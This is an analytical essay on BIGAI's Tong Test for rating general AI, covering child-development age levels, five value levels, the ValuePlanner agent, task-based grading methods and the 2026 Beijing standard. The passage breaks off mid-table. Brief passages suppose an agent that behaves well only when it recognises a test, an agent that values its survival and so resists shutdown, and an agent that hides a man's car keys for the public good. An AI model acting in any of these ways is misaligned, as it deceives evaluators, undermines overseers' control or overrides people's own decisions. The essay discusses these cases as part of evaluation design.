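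In *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Moore, Oakes and colleagues make a more modest case for borrowing from psychology. They argue that research on infant cognition can help people build and test AI systems, which they say lack human-like common sense. Infant researchers have long worked out what a subject knows without asking. For instance, they may show a baby an object that seems to pass through a wall and measure whether the baby looks at it longer than at an ordinary event. An evaluator can adopt such methods without assuming that machines develop in the same order as babies.

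### From ages to levels

On its test site, BIGAI makes the stronger assumption that levels of general AI can be mapped to stages of human development. According to BIGAI's *General Testing*, these stages include ages 3–4 and 5–6, and the aim is to measure an agent's "mental development level". BIGAI has also used this mapping to give its virtual child, Tong Tong, an age.

The parents' survey provides some of the evidence for the age bands. The team looked for the behaviours whose scores rose fastest from one age to the next:

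| Age | Behaviours among those that grew fastest |
|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | Awareness of the group, opening doors, saving a seat |
| 4 to 5 | Finding patterns, building with blocks, counting how many kinds of thing there are, washing dishes |
| 5 to 6 | Number-guessing games, understanding intentions, retracing one's own actions, knowing who owns what |

Some of these changes may have little to do with intelligence. Opening a door depends on height and strength, and washing dishes depends on whether parents allow it. Awareness of the group may grow because many Chinese children start kindergarten at about three. The scores are also based on parents' opinions. Peng, He and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later studies observe children directly.

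They report a statistically significant effect of age, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in scores. This is less damaging than it looks, because most of the remaining variation may reflect that some behaviours are much easier than others. Their calculation seems to use the average score for each of the 124 behaviours in each of three age groups. A better check would follow the same behaviours, and ideally the same children, from year to year.

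BIGAI's site does not show how the two age bands correspond to L1–L5, but the brochure's chart allows a rough guess. If "intuitive psychology" includes the puppet test, L3 would correspond to about age four. Because abstract thinking and ethics keep developing through adolescence, the 5–6 band would be near L4, and L5 would correspond to older children or adults.

But Peng, He and colleagues also define a "general" stage of development that covers ages 0 to 6, followed by a specialised stage, in which an agent masters particular fields such as mathematics, and an applied stage, in which it works in real settings. If L1–L5 all belong to the general stage, an agent that matched a six-year-old would already be at L5. The same performance could therefore place an agent at either L4 or L5.

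The ages that the test tasks correspond to are not entirely clear either. The team's test for AI models consists of eight household tasks, including packing a suitcase, doing a jigsaw and tidying a desk. The English abstract describes the skills as those of five- and six-year-olds, while the Chinese text relates the tasks to the whole period from three to six. The team compared the models only with six-year-olds, so the results can show whether a model falls short of a six-year-old, but not which younger age it matches.

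### Do machines find the same things hard?

Using childhood as a scale assumes that abilities children develop later are harder for machines. The order often has a clear reason in children, who must grasp objects before they can stack them and need some words before they can tell a story. Engineers can build abilities in a different order, so a language model can write a story without ever having handled an object.

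Roboticists call this general pattern Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s, Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Peng, He and colleagues cite AlphaGo, which beat leading professionals at the board game Go but could do nothing else. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which compares AI with well-educated adults across ten cognitive abilities, describes the models of its time as narrower than these adults overall but far smarter on some tasks.

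The BIGAI team ran into the same problem when choosing its tasks. Counting to ten is a milestone for a child but trivial for a computer, and the same is true of direct tests of memory and arithmetic. The team removed such tasks from the set for machines because it judged that they do not reflect a machine's stage of development. It kept, however, a task in which the agent sorts and counts objects in a room.

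This is a sensible way to find out what machines still cannot do, but it undermines the idea of a cognitive age. Suppose ten tasks are typical of six-year-olds, and a model completes five of them easily and fails the other five. It scores 50% on the full set, but zero if the researchers first remove the five easy tasks as unsuitable for machines. The model would seem much younger although its abilities had not changed. Scores in other frameworks also depend on the choice of measure. In *A Definition of AGI*, for example, mathematics counts for a tenth of the total score.

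An example in the Beijing standard provides a small test of the assumption that the same tasks are difficult for children and AI models. It gives scores for children and two unnamed multimodal models on eight household tasks. The children did best at the jigsaw, with 88%, and worst at cleaning a room and packing a suitcase, with 50% and 52%. The first model did best at packing the suitcase, with 55%, and scored only 15% on the jigsaw. If the assumption held, the children's and models' scores would rise and fall together, but the correlation with the children's scores is about −0.5 for the first model and about +0.2 for the second.

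With only eight tasks, either result could be due to chance, and the standard does not explain how the testers scored the children. The figures also measure how difficult the tasks are for children in general, which is only a rough guide to the age at which children learn them. Still, the figures do not support the assumption.

Peng, He and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The models did relatively well on tasks that needed some reasoning and a few simple actions, such as choosing a gift, but badly on tasks that needed a long series of movements, such as building with blocks. The researchers attribute this to training on text and still images, with little experience of acting and seeing the result. If they are right, the number of physical steps in a task would predict a model's success better than the age at which children master it.

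The Tong Test partly answers this objection by grading each ability separately, so a machine does not have to develop evenly. A model could have L5 in language and L1 in motor skills, and this profile would be more informative than a single mental age. An evaluator could easily record Moravec's paradox, which is mostly a contrast between reasoning and physical skill, because the test treats these as separate dimensions.

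The reply works less well within a dimension. A grade of L5 in cognition and reasoning suggests that the agent can also handle L1 to L4. But the chart puts intuitive physics at L2 and abstract thinking at L5. A model might well solve equations but misjudge whether a pile of plates will fall. It would then succeed at an L5 ability and fail at an L2 one, so no single grade would describe its results. Separate grades also lose their purpose if BIGAI combines them into one mental age.

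Evaluators could find out how serious the problem is by giving many agents tasks from all five levels of one ability and counting how often an agent passes a higher level after failing a lower one. If this rarely happened, the order would hold for machines, whatever its origin. Peng, He and colleagues suggest using item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from who passes which tasks. They propose to set the difficulties from children's performance. That would improve the scale for children, but only data from machines can show whether it also fits machines.

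Another defence of the childhood scale is its purpose, which BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* describes as testing the basic abilities that an agent needs to enter human society. A household robot has to know that objects fall and that things belong to people, whether or not this knowledge is easy to program. This justifies using what young children can do as a checklist, but not the order of the levels or the conversion of a score into an age.

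A scale based on what is hard for machines would need constant revision, because engineers keep making difficult tasks easy, and an L4 from one year might be an L2 a few years later. The abilities of a typical six-year-old change far more slowly, so researchers could use them to compare agents built decades apart.

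## The five levels of value

The Tong Test's sixth grade is for values. Peng and colleagues order them from physiological and survival needs, through emotional and social values, to group values. This order suggests one kind of value per level, with physiological needs lowest, but they also call survival needs the most basic level. Broadly, the scale moves from looking after oneself to caring about the people nearby and then about a whole community.

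### Where the levels come from

Child development helped to shape the ability levels. For values, Peng and colleagues turned to three psychological theories of what people want.

Abraham Maslow proposed his hierarchy of needs in 1943. It starts with physiological needs such as food and rises through safety, love and esteem to self-actualisation, the wish to become everything one can be. Lower needs generally come first, so a starving person thinks about food before friendship. Programmers can use this rule to decide what a simulated person does next. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025), for example, puts hunger and fatigue before relationships.

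Clayton Alderfer reduced Maslow's hierarchy to three groups in 1969: existence, relatedness and growth, or ERG. In his theory, people can pursue all three at once, and someone who cannot satisfy a higher need may turn back to a lower one, for example by asking for more pay when a job is lonely. Other successors to Maslow also made the order less strict, according to *Learning to Simulate Daily Activities via Modeling Dynamic Human Needs* (2023).

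Peng and colleagues cite a 1987 article in which Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky traced values to three requirements of human life: biological needs, coordination between people, and the welfare and survival of groups. Schwartz's later theory arranges ten values, including security, achievement and benevolence, in a circle rather than in levels. Neighbouring values tend to support each other, and opposite ones tend to conflict.

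The table matches the theories to the Tong Test's sequence. The matching is approximate and is an interpretation.

| Tong Test | Maslow | Alderfer | Schwartz and Bilsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological and survival needs | Physiological needs, safety | Existence | Biological needs |
| Emotional and social values | Love, esteem | Relatedness | Coordination between people |
| Group values | – | – | Welfare and survival of groups |
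| – | Self-actualisation | Growth | – |

Schwartz and Bilsky's three requirements match the levels most closely. They are probably the source of the top level, since neither Maslow nor Alderfer put the group at the top. Chinese philosophy may also have influenced the levels. BIGAI's brochure describes Chinese thought as starting from one's own heart and extending to other people, and the levels widen in the same way.

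Personal growth has no obvious place on the scale, so an agent that learned to paint in its free time would be hard to grade. Peng and colleagues do, however, cite promising results from AI systems that discover new skills through curiosity.

A bigger problem is that the levels can't represent conflicts between values. An agent that wants power over people and one that wants to be kind to them both have social values, so they might reach the same level. The order of the levels is also open to dispute. Peng and colleagues rate cleaning a messy table at value level 2 and attribute it to an aesthetic demand for tidiness, but later versions of Maslow's hierarchy usually place aesthetic needs near the top.

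A BIGAI team has since tried a design without levels. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ValuePlanner, an agent that decides for itself what to do in a simulated home. They adapted Schwartz's ten values into seven: bodily security, secure surroundings, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment (making everyday activities more meaningful). Each agent's "persona" is its set of weights for the seven values.

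This profile is more informative than a single level, but it covers less of the Tong Test's scale. The simulated agent lives alone, so Zhang and colleagues left out power, tradition and universalism, and combined kindness to others and rule-following into stewardship. Their experiment therefore cannot test group values and can hardly test social ones.

### The difference from value in reinforcement learning

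In reinforcement learning, the value of a state s depends on the agent's policy π, which is its rule for choosing actions:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

r₁, r₂, … are the rewards the agent receives at each step after leaving s. E is the average over all possible outcomes when the agent follows π, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 when it has cleared a table, and γ is 0.9. If its policy takes it straight to the table and finishes the job on the third step, its present state has a value of 0.9², or 0.81. If its policy wanders around and finishes on the tenth step, the same state has a value of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The values differ even though a clear table is equally important in both cases, because value in this sense is a forecast of how much reward the robot will collect.

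The values in the V-system are lasting preferences that may apply only within a game, or across a society or an agent's whole life. Developers can specify them or let the agent learn them, for instance from people's choices.

ValuePlanner's formula is a concrete version of this idea:

ΔV(τ) = Σₜ w · ΔVₜ

Here τ is everything the agent did during a period, ΔVₜ lists how much step t advanced each of the seven values, and w lists the agent's weights. Suppose cleaning the kitchen adds 6 to stewardship and playing a game adds 5 to pleasure. An agent with weights of 0.8 for stewardship and 0.2 for pleasure gains 4.8 from cleaning and 1 from playing, so it cleans. With the weights reversed, it gains 1.2 from cleaning and 4 from playing, so it plays.

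Zhang and colleagues calculate this sum after the agent has acted, whereas value in reinforcement learning is an expectation about the future. They also include diminishing returns, so wiping the same table ten times is worth little more than wiping it once.

But the contrast with reinforcement learning is weaker than it looks, because a preference corresponds most naturally to a reward, which defines the agent's goal. An engineer could use ValuePlanner's weighted gains as rewards for an ordinary learning system, as long as the system recorded what it had already done. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent tries to maximise value in either sense. The main difference is that a reward usually applies to one task, while the V-system is supposed to apply to everything the agent does.

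### The value-causality-behaviour chain

In the example of the monkey and the bananas, the value is hunger and the behaviour is climbing the tree. Hunger first gives the monkey a task, which is to get from the states in which it has no bananas (φ_initial in the test's notation) to the states in which it has some (φ_target). Physical and physiological laws then determine which routes lead there. The monkey's legs are not strong enough to jump that high against gravity, but there is enough friction between its hands and the trunk for it to climb.

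ValuePlanner follows almost the same steps. Given the persona and a description of the home, a language model proposes goals, and a second copy of the model criticises them. A conventional planning program then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches each goal. If no sequence exists, for example because the goal is to put an object somewhere it cannot go, the program reports this and the model revises the goal.

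Zhang and colleagues tested the agent with five personas, starting each one once rested and fed and once tired and hungry. The agent's average value gain was 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best of four rival designs. Another language model judged the gains, but its judgments agreed well with those of 13 people who compared pairs of runs. An exhausted "Achiever" slept before pursuing its projects. From the same starting point, a "Hedonist" relaxed and a "Steward" cleaned.

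The chain is therefore a workable design for an agent, but Peng and colleagues' suggestion that it may be the root of intelligence is much harder to support. A person who flinches from a hot pan or drives to a former office out of habit has not derived a task from a value, and people sometimes act first and find a reason afterwards.

The main difficulty in testing is that an evaluator has to work backwards from behaviour to value. Anyone who sees a monkey climb a tree has to guess the value behind it. The monkey may be hungry, escaping from a leopard or fetching food for its young. Peng and colleagues' example of the messy table has the same ambiguity. They attribute the cleaning to a wish for tidiness that may belong to the person who cleans or to someone else.

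### Testing an agent without giving it a goal

A value test gives the agent no target, but Peng and colleagues want to grade the agent on how far it completes the test tasks for the value dimension. The evaluator therefore has an answer in mind that the agent must find without instructions. An agent that did something equally worthwhile instead of the planned task could get a low grade.

The method assumes that an agent's values affect the tasks it chooses. There is some evidence for this in people. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 176 people to imagine a room containing 25 or 32 objects and invent at least three ways of passing the time there. Another 75 people rated the tasks. Participants who valued openness to change more, which includes novelty and independence, invented tasks that the raters found more novel and more fun.

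The effect was modest. Values affected the tasks on average, but an evaluator could not reliably work out one person's values from three tasks. The researchers detected no similar effect for a second dimension of values, self-interest versus concern for others, which matters more for the upper levels of the Tong Test.

Lu and colleagues gave the same exercise to OpenAI's GPT-4o, together with the participants' psychological profiles. About 74% of the tasks GPT-4o invented were mental or artistic, and 5% involved relaxation or housework, compared with 32% of the human tasks. When another person was in the room, 24% of GPT-4o's tasks had more than one player, compared with 58% of people's tasks.

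An evaluator might take this as a sign that GPT-4o has weak social values. Lu and colleagues suspect that it lacks human-like motivation, but they also point to its training, which favours answers that people find engaging and may discourage dull ones such as resting or cleaning. Raters found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and more fun than the humans' tasks. An evaluator who applied the human pattern to the model might therefore conclude that it values novelty, although the profiles it was given were those of the participants.

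GPT-4o is an old model, and it only described tasks in writing. Newer models might do better, but they would still need a prompt before they acted. Lu and colleagues told the model to use the objects to pass the time, and ValuePlanner's instructions define all seven values and tell the model to maximise them. Such a test measures how well an agent pursues the values it is given. To find out what it values without such guidance, an evaluator would have to vary the prompt and check whether its choices stayed much the same.

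Inaction is also hard to interpret. An agent that leaves a baby crying may not care, but it may also have failed to hear the baby or not know how to help. A simple check is to repeat the scene and ask the agent to comfort the baby. If it does so competently, it probably did not notice or did not care the first time. The agent's condition matters too, since one with an almost empty battery may have a good reason to recharge first.

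### Why did the agent move the cup?

Peng and colleagues' main example is a cup dangerously close to the edge of a table. They say that if the agent moves the cup to a safer place without being asked, this reflects the value of safety.

It could also reflect a preference for objects to stand in the middle of tables. Or the agent may have learned from videos and stories that people move cups away from edges, and may be copying them without caring what happens to the cup. In the original scene, all three explanations lead to the same action.

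An evaluator could separate them with two pairs of scenes. The first pair separates safety from tidiness:

- **Scene A:** Several glass cups stand in a perfectly straight row along the edge of the table, which is neat but dangerous.
- **Scene B:** One cup stands in the middle of the table among scattered papers, which is untidy but safe.

The second pair separates safety from a copied habit:

- **Scene C:** The cups form the same row along the edge, but have magnetic bases. The agent has already tried to knock one over and found that it stays in place.
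- **Scene D:** An unfamiliar glass object stands neatly in the middle of a shelf. The agent has seen similar objects slide off whenever the washing machine runs, and someone has just switched it on.

| Scene | Concern for safety | Liking for tidiness | Copied habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: neat row at the edge | Moves the cups | Leaves them | Moves the cups |
| B: cup among papers | Leaves everything | Tidies up | Leaves everything |
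| C: magnetic cups at the edge | Leaves them | Leaves them | Moves the cups |
| D: unfamiliar object on a shaking shelf | Moves the object | Leaves it | Leaves it |

Each explanation predicts a different pattern across the four scenes. The evaluator would have to repeat the scenes with other objects and rooms, because an agent may have several motives and does not always act the same way. The evaluator could also make the action require a sacrifice, such as interrupting a game the agent had chosen to play, to help show how strong a motive is.

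Zhang and colleagues showed people 16 recordings of ValuePlanner and asked them to rank the seven values by importance to the agent. The rankings were clearly better than chance. But the observers chose from a list of values that the researchers knew were in the agent's instructions, which made the task much easier than identifying unknown motives.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much thousands of the agent's goals contributed to each value. Goals that contributed to stewardship, such as tidying a room, tended to contribute to secure surroundings as well. These two values are therefore among the hardest to tell apart by observation, even in an agent whose weights the researchers chose. Pleasure and stewardship were easier to tell apart because few goals served both.

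No set of scenes can exclude every other explanation for an agent's behaviour. An agent that recognised the tests might behave well in them and differently elsewhere. Many different rewards can also fit the same actions, as researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour have long known. Further scenes can rule out some of them, which is often enough in practice. If an agent protects people and objects from many unfamiliar dangers, and ignores harmless scenes that only look dangerous, it makes little difference whether its concern began as imitation, since children also learn many of their values by copying.

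### Human drives and human interests

The scheme combines having drives like a person's, such as hunger and a need for company, with serving people's interests, though an agent could do either without the other. Peng and colleagues want AGI to share humans' basic dimensions of value so that it can learn people's preferences from limited contact with them.

This argument has some merit, because an agent with a concept of tiredness can interpret a yawn more quickly than one that must first discover that people need sleep. But an agent can have that concept without being tired. A nurse who has just had lunch can tell that a patient is hungry and bring food without sharing the hunger.

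BIGAI researchers have built agents with drives of their own. In *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a language model desires such as social contact, personal fulfilment and self-care, and let it choose activities to satisfy them. In his ICLR abstract, Zhu likewise describes Tong Tong as driven by "her own value system". Such agents are useful for simulating people, but an agent that desires social contact will not necessarily treat others well.

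*Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Embodied Agent-Human Adaptation* (2025) places an assistant in a simulated home with a user who chooses goals based on hidden values and gives only indirect hints when the assistant asks. The assistant has to work out what the user wants, which it can do well without wanting any of those things itself.

Human-like drives can also be bad for other people. Power is one of Schwartz's ten values, and someone who gives it a high weight still has a human value system. An AI that shares the dimensions of human value could therefore still harm people if it weights them unacceptably.

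Another scene could help separate the two. A cup of hot tea sits at the edge of a table above the agent's charging dock, another sits at the edge of a table above a baby, and the agent has time to move only one. An agent that moves the cup above the dock may value mainly its own safety.

Engineers have a practical reason to give a robot survival needs, because it can't do its work with a flat battery or a broken arm. The survey *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023) describes a hierarchy of needs for robots, modelled on Maslow's, in which safety comes first, then basic needs, then the capabilities the robot needs for its work.

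Even an agent that cared only about being useful would recharge its battery, because it could not help anyone otherwise. It would treat survival as a means, and could give it up when survival no longer helped. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would have a reason to resist being switched off. Other goals can also create such a reason, since an agent that is switched off cannot finish its work, but the value placed on survival would remain after the work was done.

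The practical reason no longer applies in a purely simulated home. ValuePlanner's agent has levels of energy and fullness because its designers programmed them, and it eats because they made eating worthwhile. This makes its day look more human and gives it something to do when nobody needs help. But if the agent is meant to serve a household, evaluators could give a better grade to one that simply maintained itself well enough to do the job.

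### Does a higher level mean a safer agent?

A higher level indicates that an agent's concerns extend to more people. That does not necessarily make it safer, for several reasons.

First, the level does not show which value takes priority. Peng and colleagues give an agent the highest level at which it can complete tasks, so an agent might help its community in ordinary conditions but put its own survival first in an emergency. This would be normal under Maslow's ordering. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics reverse that order and put a robot's protection of its own existence last. An evaluator could test priorities directly by having the baby cry when the agent's battery is almost empty.

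Second, group values can conflict with what individuals want. An agent that cares about public safety might hide an elderly man's car keys because it thinks he is a dangerous driver. It may be right about his driving, but many people would prefer that it leave the decision to his family and doctor. An agent that cared only about tidiness would have no reason to hide the keys. People also disagree about what is good for a group, and about which group should count.

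Third, an agent with good aims may act on mistaken beliefs. If it cares about more things, it has more reasons to intervene and more opportunities to do damage.

Peng and colleagues rely for protection on the separate systems that would constrain the agent from outside. They want the agent to act on the values of human society rather than those of particular people or organisations. In the example of the elderly driver, such a system could reject the plan before the agent went looking for the keys, or stop the agent when it reached for them.

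This is a sensible precaution, because a fault in the agent's values would not automatically affect the system that checks it. But Peng and colleagues do not explain how the system would decide what to allow. Its designers would still have to settle the disagreements about values that make the agent hard to design. The system would also have to interpret situations well enough to distinguish taking a man's keys, which may be wrong, from carrying them to him, which is helpful.

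Neither of ValuePlanner's two checks on goals is the independent constraint that Peng and colleagues call for. Its planning program rejects goals that the agent cannot reach, but does not test whether they are acceptable. The language model that criticises the goals evaluates them by the agent's own weights, so it would not flag a selfish plan from a selfish agent.

BIGAI's brochure describes a Beijing laboratory for AI safety and standards that plans to combine external supervision with mechanisms inside the AI system. The Tong Test's value grade, however, covers only the agent. A household thinking of buying a robot would find it more useful to know how the agent and its constraints behave together.

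### What BIGAI tests now

BIGAI's public test site splits the original idea into two kinds of test. Value Testing covers the orientation, stability and regulation of values, and uses an in-house dataset. Autonomy Testing places agents in home scenes where they must define their own tasks, and mainly assesses how good those tasks are and whether the agents carry them out. The example of the cup at the table's edge now seems to fit Autonomy Testing better. The 2026 Beijing standard includes a formula for such self-generated tasks.

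Orientation presumably means which values a system favours. Stability is whether those values stay the same when evaluators change the conditions, for example by rewording a question. BIGAI does not define regulation on the site, but the term may mean how well a system balances its values, or how well developers can adjust them.

If it means adjustment, evaluators will have to look at all the values together. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) describes experiments in which changing certain values in a language model, either through its instructions or by altering features of its internal activity, also changed other values. A developer who made a household agent more cautious could therefore unintentionally make it less helpful.

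BIGAI's *Specialized Testing* lists further tests under "value alignment", including *ValueBench* (2024), which draws on psychological questionnaires covering hundreds of values. *ValueBench* compared the value orientations of six language models and tested how well the models understood relations between values.

Questionnaires are cheap to run and make it easy to test whether a model's values are stable. For *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found that advanced models did not reflect the diversity of human values. They treat a model's values as a stable pattern in its judgments and, like the designers of the Tong Test, infer them from what the model does. But the only behavior they observe is answering questions, and a model can consistently agree that safety matters and still walk past the cup.

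BIGAI's public rankings contain no value scores, so they don't show which of the five value levels a model such as GPT-5 has reached. The main table gives only scores for the eight simulated household tasks, such as tidying a room, and their average. The site's other general ranking gives only a total for each model.

The closest thing to a public result comes from NormAct, another of the specialised tests. It gives a model an ordinary task in a scene where an unstated social norm limits what the model should do. The models tested, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached the stated goal in 67.3% of cases but complied with the hidden norm in only 26.4%. When the developers added a program that suggested relevant norms before the model made its plan, overall success rose from 24.2% to 46.7%. The developers conclude that the models generally know the norms but often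 fail to apply them to the scene.

NormAct tests how a model pursues a goal it is given, so it does not show what the model would choose to do by itself. The result is still relevant to the value levels. It suggests that a model may score low on a value test because it fails to notice what matters in a scene, even if it would respond well once someone pointed it out.

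## How performance becomes a rating

BIGAI has published two different ways to rate an agent based on its successes and failures. The 2024 article on the Tong Test gives an agent six grades, one for each dimension. The 2026 Beijing standard covers only vision in the home and gives two scores, one for tasks the tester sets and one for tasks the agent sets itself.

### Six grades from a list of tasks

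Peng and colleagues label each task with the levels it requires. The agent's grade in each dimension is the highest level of task it can complete, and the test result is an ordered list (vector) of the six grades.

Suppose an evaluator gives a household robot five tasks. The labels for clearing a messy table come from the article, and the other labels are invented. A dash means the task makes no real demand on that dimension.

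| Task | Vision | Language | Cognition | Motor | Learning | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a messy table | 2 | – | 3 | 3 | – | 2 | Completed |
| Fetch a toy from a spoken description | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | Completed |
| Answer questions about a story | – | 4 | 3 | – | – | – | Completed |
| Work out which switch controls which lamp | 2 | – | 2 | 1 | 2 | – | Completed |
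| Comfort a crying baby, unprompted | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | – | 3 | Failed |

The robot's rating, (3, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2), lists the highest level it completed in each column. This is more useful than a pass rate of 80% because it shows that the robot is better at language than at learning. Averages often hide such differences. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that two language models that score 63% and 65% on a mathematics benchmark may differ a great deal in algebra and geometry.

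The six grades do not show whether the robot can use its abilities together. It earned its 4 in language by answering questions about a story, without having to move or look at anything. It might fail a task labelled (3, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2) even though it has the grade required in every dimension. Peng and colleagues say that a rating should also reflect how well the dimensions work together, but their method grades each one separately. An evaluator could also give the robot tasks that match its full vector and report how many it completes.

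Grading by the highest completed level also favours agents that get more attempts, because the article sets no pass mark. An agent that succeeds at 10% of level 5 tasks has a 65% chance of completing at least one if it attempts ten. It could then receive the same grade as an agent that succeeds every time.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a way around this. It labels written questions from 0 to 5 on each of several kinds of demand, such as knowledge of natural science, then plots a model's success rate at each level and fits an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, assuming that the question's other demands are lower. If an agent completed 60% of level 3 tasks, 35% of level 4 tasks and 10% of level 5 tasks, its ability would be about 3.4 however many attempts it had, though more attempts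 would make the estimate more precise.

### Finding the ability that failed

When the robot completes a task, it gets credit in every dimension the task draws on, but when it fails, the evaluator does not know which dimension was responsible for the failure. This is a problem of credit assignment, or working out how much each part of a system contributed to a result.

The robot's results on other tasks help narrow down why it failed to comfort the baby. It showed level 3 in vision and motor skills and level 2 in language, so the most likely causes are cognition, where the task demanded level 4, and values, where it demanded level 3. The robot may not have understood what would calm the baby, or it may not have wanted to help. Peng and colleagues give no method for telling which.

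Psychologists who design educational tests have such methods, known as cognitive diagnosis models. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, use one called DINA. It starts from a table, the Q-matrix, with a 1 wherever a task requires a skill and a 0 everywhere else. For a given agent and task, the model calculates:

η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × … × α_K^q_K

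αₖ is 1 if the agent has mastered skill k and 0 if it has not, and qₖ is the entry in the Q-matrix for that skill. If the task does not require a skill, the exponent is 0 and the skill makes no difference. η is therefore 1 only if the agent has every skill that the task requires. In that case the agent succeeds with probability c, which is usually below 1 because agents sometimes slip. Otherwise it succeeds with probability g, which is usually above 0 because agents are sometimes lucky.

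Suppose the robot either has or lacks each of two skills, level 4 cognition and level 3 values. Let c be 0.9 and g be 0.1, with all four combinations equally likely at first. The evaluator then runs two more tasks. One requires level 4 cognition but makes few demands on values, such as explaining, when asked, why two children are quarrelling. The other requires level 3 values but only simple reasoning, such as bringing a blanket to someone who is shivering, without being asked. The robot fails to explain the quarrel but brings the blanket.

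| What the robot has | Before any of these tasks | After failing with the baby | After all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| Cognition only | 25% | 32% | 1% |
| Values only | 25% | 32% | 88% |
| Neither | 25% | 32% | 10% |

The failure with the baby shows only that the robot probably lacks something. After two more tasks, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the problem is cognition.

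The diagnosis depends on correctly labelling the skills each task requires, which is difficult even for written questions. Arda and colleagues had a language model list the skills that thousands of questions required, then asked three people to check 780 of the links between questions and skills. The majority accepted 84% of the links they checked. Liu and colleagues first sorted 903 difficult mathematics problems into 28 groups by the content of the questions and solutions, then used the answers of 2,765 language models to correct the skill labels.

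Both methods would be harder to use in a simulated home. An agent can solve a jigsaw by studying the picture or by trying every piece in every position, so the skills a task requires depend partly on how the agent approaches it. DINA also assumes that an agent cannot make up for a missing skill with a strong one. Far fewer models have taken BIGAI's test than have answered standard sets of written questions. However, careful selection could reduce the number of tasks needed. Arda and colleagues found that they could predict a model's benchmark scores from 20 answers chosen to suit that model about as well as from 100 chosen at random.

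The test platform can also make it unclear how much of a grade the model has earned. If a model lacks one of the abilities, Peng and colleagues propose adding an adapter, which supplies that ability from built-in programs. A chatbot can then be tested in a simulated kitchen, but its grade for motor skills may largely reflect the adapter. In their 2025 study of household tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave models ready-made commands, including one that walks the simulated body to an object and picks it up. A model that uses this command has decided to fetch a cup, but it has not worked out how to walk or grip the handle. To grade motor skills fairly, an evaluator would have to leave out any dimension that the adapter supplies, or test the adapter alone and compare.

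### From six grades to one level

Peng and colleagues refer to five overall levels of AGI, but their article contains no rule for combining six grades into one level. The invented robot, with grades of (3, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2), could be placed at three different levels depending on the rule. Its lowest grade would make it L2, its highest would make it L4, and its average of 2.83 would round to L3.

An average uses all six grades, but it lets strength in one dimension hide weakness in another. An agent with grades of (5, 5, 4, 1, 1, 1) has the same average as the robot, although it can barely move, hardly learns and cares about little beyond its own survival. An average also treats the steps between levels as equal. Nothing in the article implies that moving from L1 to L2 in vision is as large an advance as moving from L4 to L5 in values.

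Using the lowest grade as the overall level fits the article's definition of AGI better, because Peng and colleagues require an AGI to have all five of their features, and good eyesight should not compensate for bad values. But a robot with L1 motor skills and L5 in everything else would then have the same overall level as one with L1 throughout, which would mislead anyone who wanted a companion to talk to. A compromise would be to set a minimum for values and a few essential abilities, and to report the remaining grades separately.

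There is also a good case against an overall level. Ben Goertzel told Mindplex that he doubted any single decisive test of AGI would be meaningful, because AGI has many dimensions and different systems will do well on different ones. The OECD keeps the nine domains of its AI indicators separate.

BIGAI, however, has published overall ratings. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024), Tong Tong behaved like a three- to four-year-old when tested with TongTest and a rating standard for AGI. The announcement doesn't include a six-number result that readers could use to check the age. Two years later, Peng, He and colleagues still left an overall index to future work. They call it the GSA-Index, after the general, specialised and applicable stages of development they propose.

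### The Beijing standard

The standard, DB11/T 2520—2026, is voluntary, as the "T" in its number indicates. BIGAI drafted it with Peking University, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, a research institute in Hefei and six companies, including Alibaba, iFlytek and ZTE.

The Beijing standard defines AGI as AI that learns and generalises efficiently, and that can respond to a complex, changing environment by generating and completing tasks nobody has defined in advance. The definition keeps the open-ended tasks and self-driven task generation of the 2024 article. It leaves out causal understanding, embodiment and value alignment, so a capable agent with harmful aims could qualify.

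The tester selects M categories of task and runs two kinds of test in each. In the test of task generalisation, the system generates relevant and irrelevant household tasks and gives the agent explicit instructions and a time limit. In the test of self-generated tasks, the agent has a time limit but no instructions.

### The score for task generalisation

The formula for the first test is:

T = μ − λσ

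μ is the agent's mean accuracy over the M categories. σ is the standard deviation, which measures how far its accuracy in the separate categories tends to lie from that mean:

σ = √[(1/M) Σᵢ (fᵢ − μ)²]

λ sets the size of the penalty for uneven results, and the drafters suggest a value between 0.5 and 2. The accuracy in category i is:

fᵢ = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

TP is the number of tasks the agent correctly completed, TN is the number it correctly ignored, FP is the number it wrongly completed, and FN is the number it wrongly ignored.

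An annex gives an example with eight household tasks and two unnamed multimodal models. The first model's accuracies, in percent, are 55, 40, 30, 29, 33, 13, 24 and 15. Their mean, μ, is 0.299, and their standard deviation is 0.127. With λ = 1, the model scores 0.299 − 0.127 = 0.172, as the annex reports. The annex also lists results for children but no score, which would be about 0.547 by the same formula.

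| | μ | σ | T with λ = 0.5 | T with λ = 1 | T with λ = 2 |
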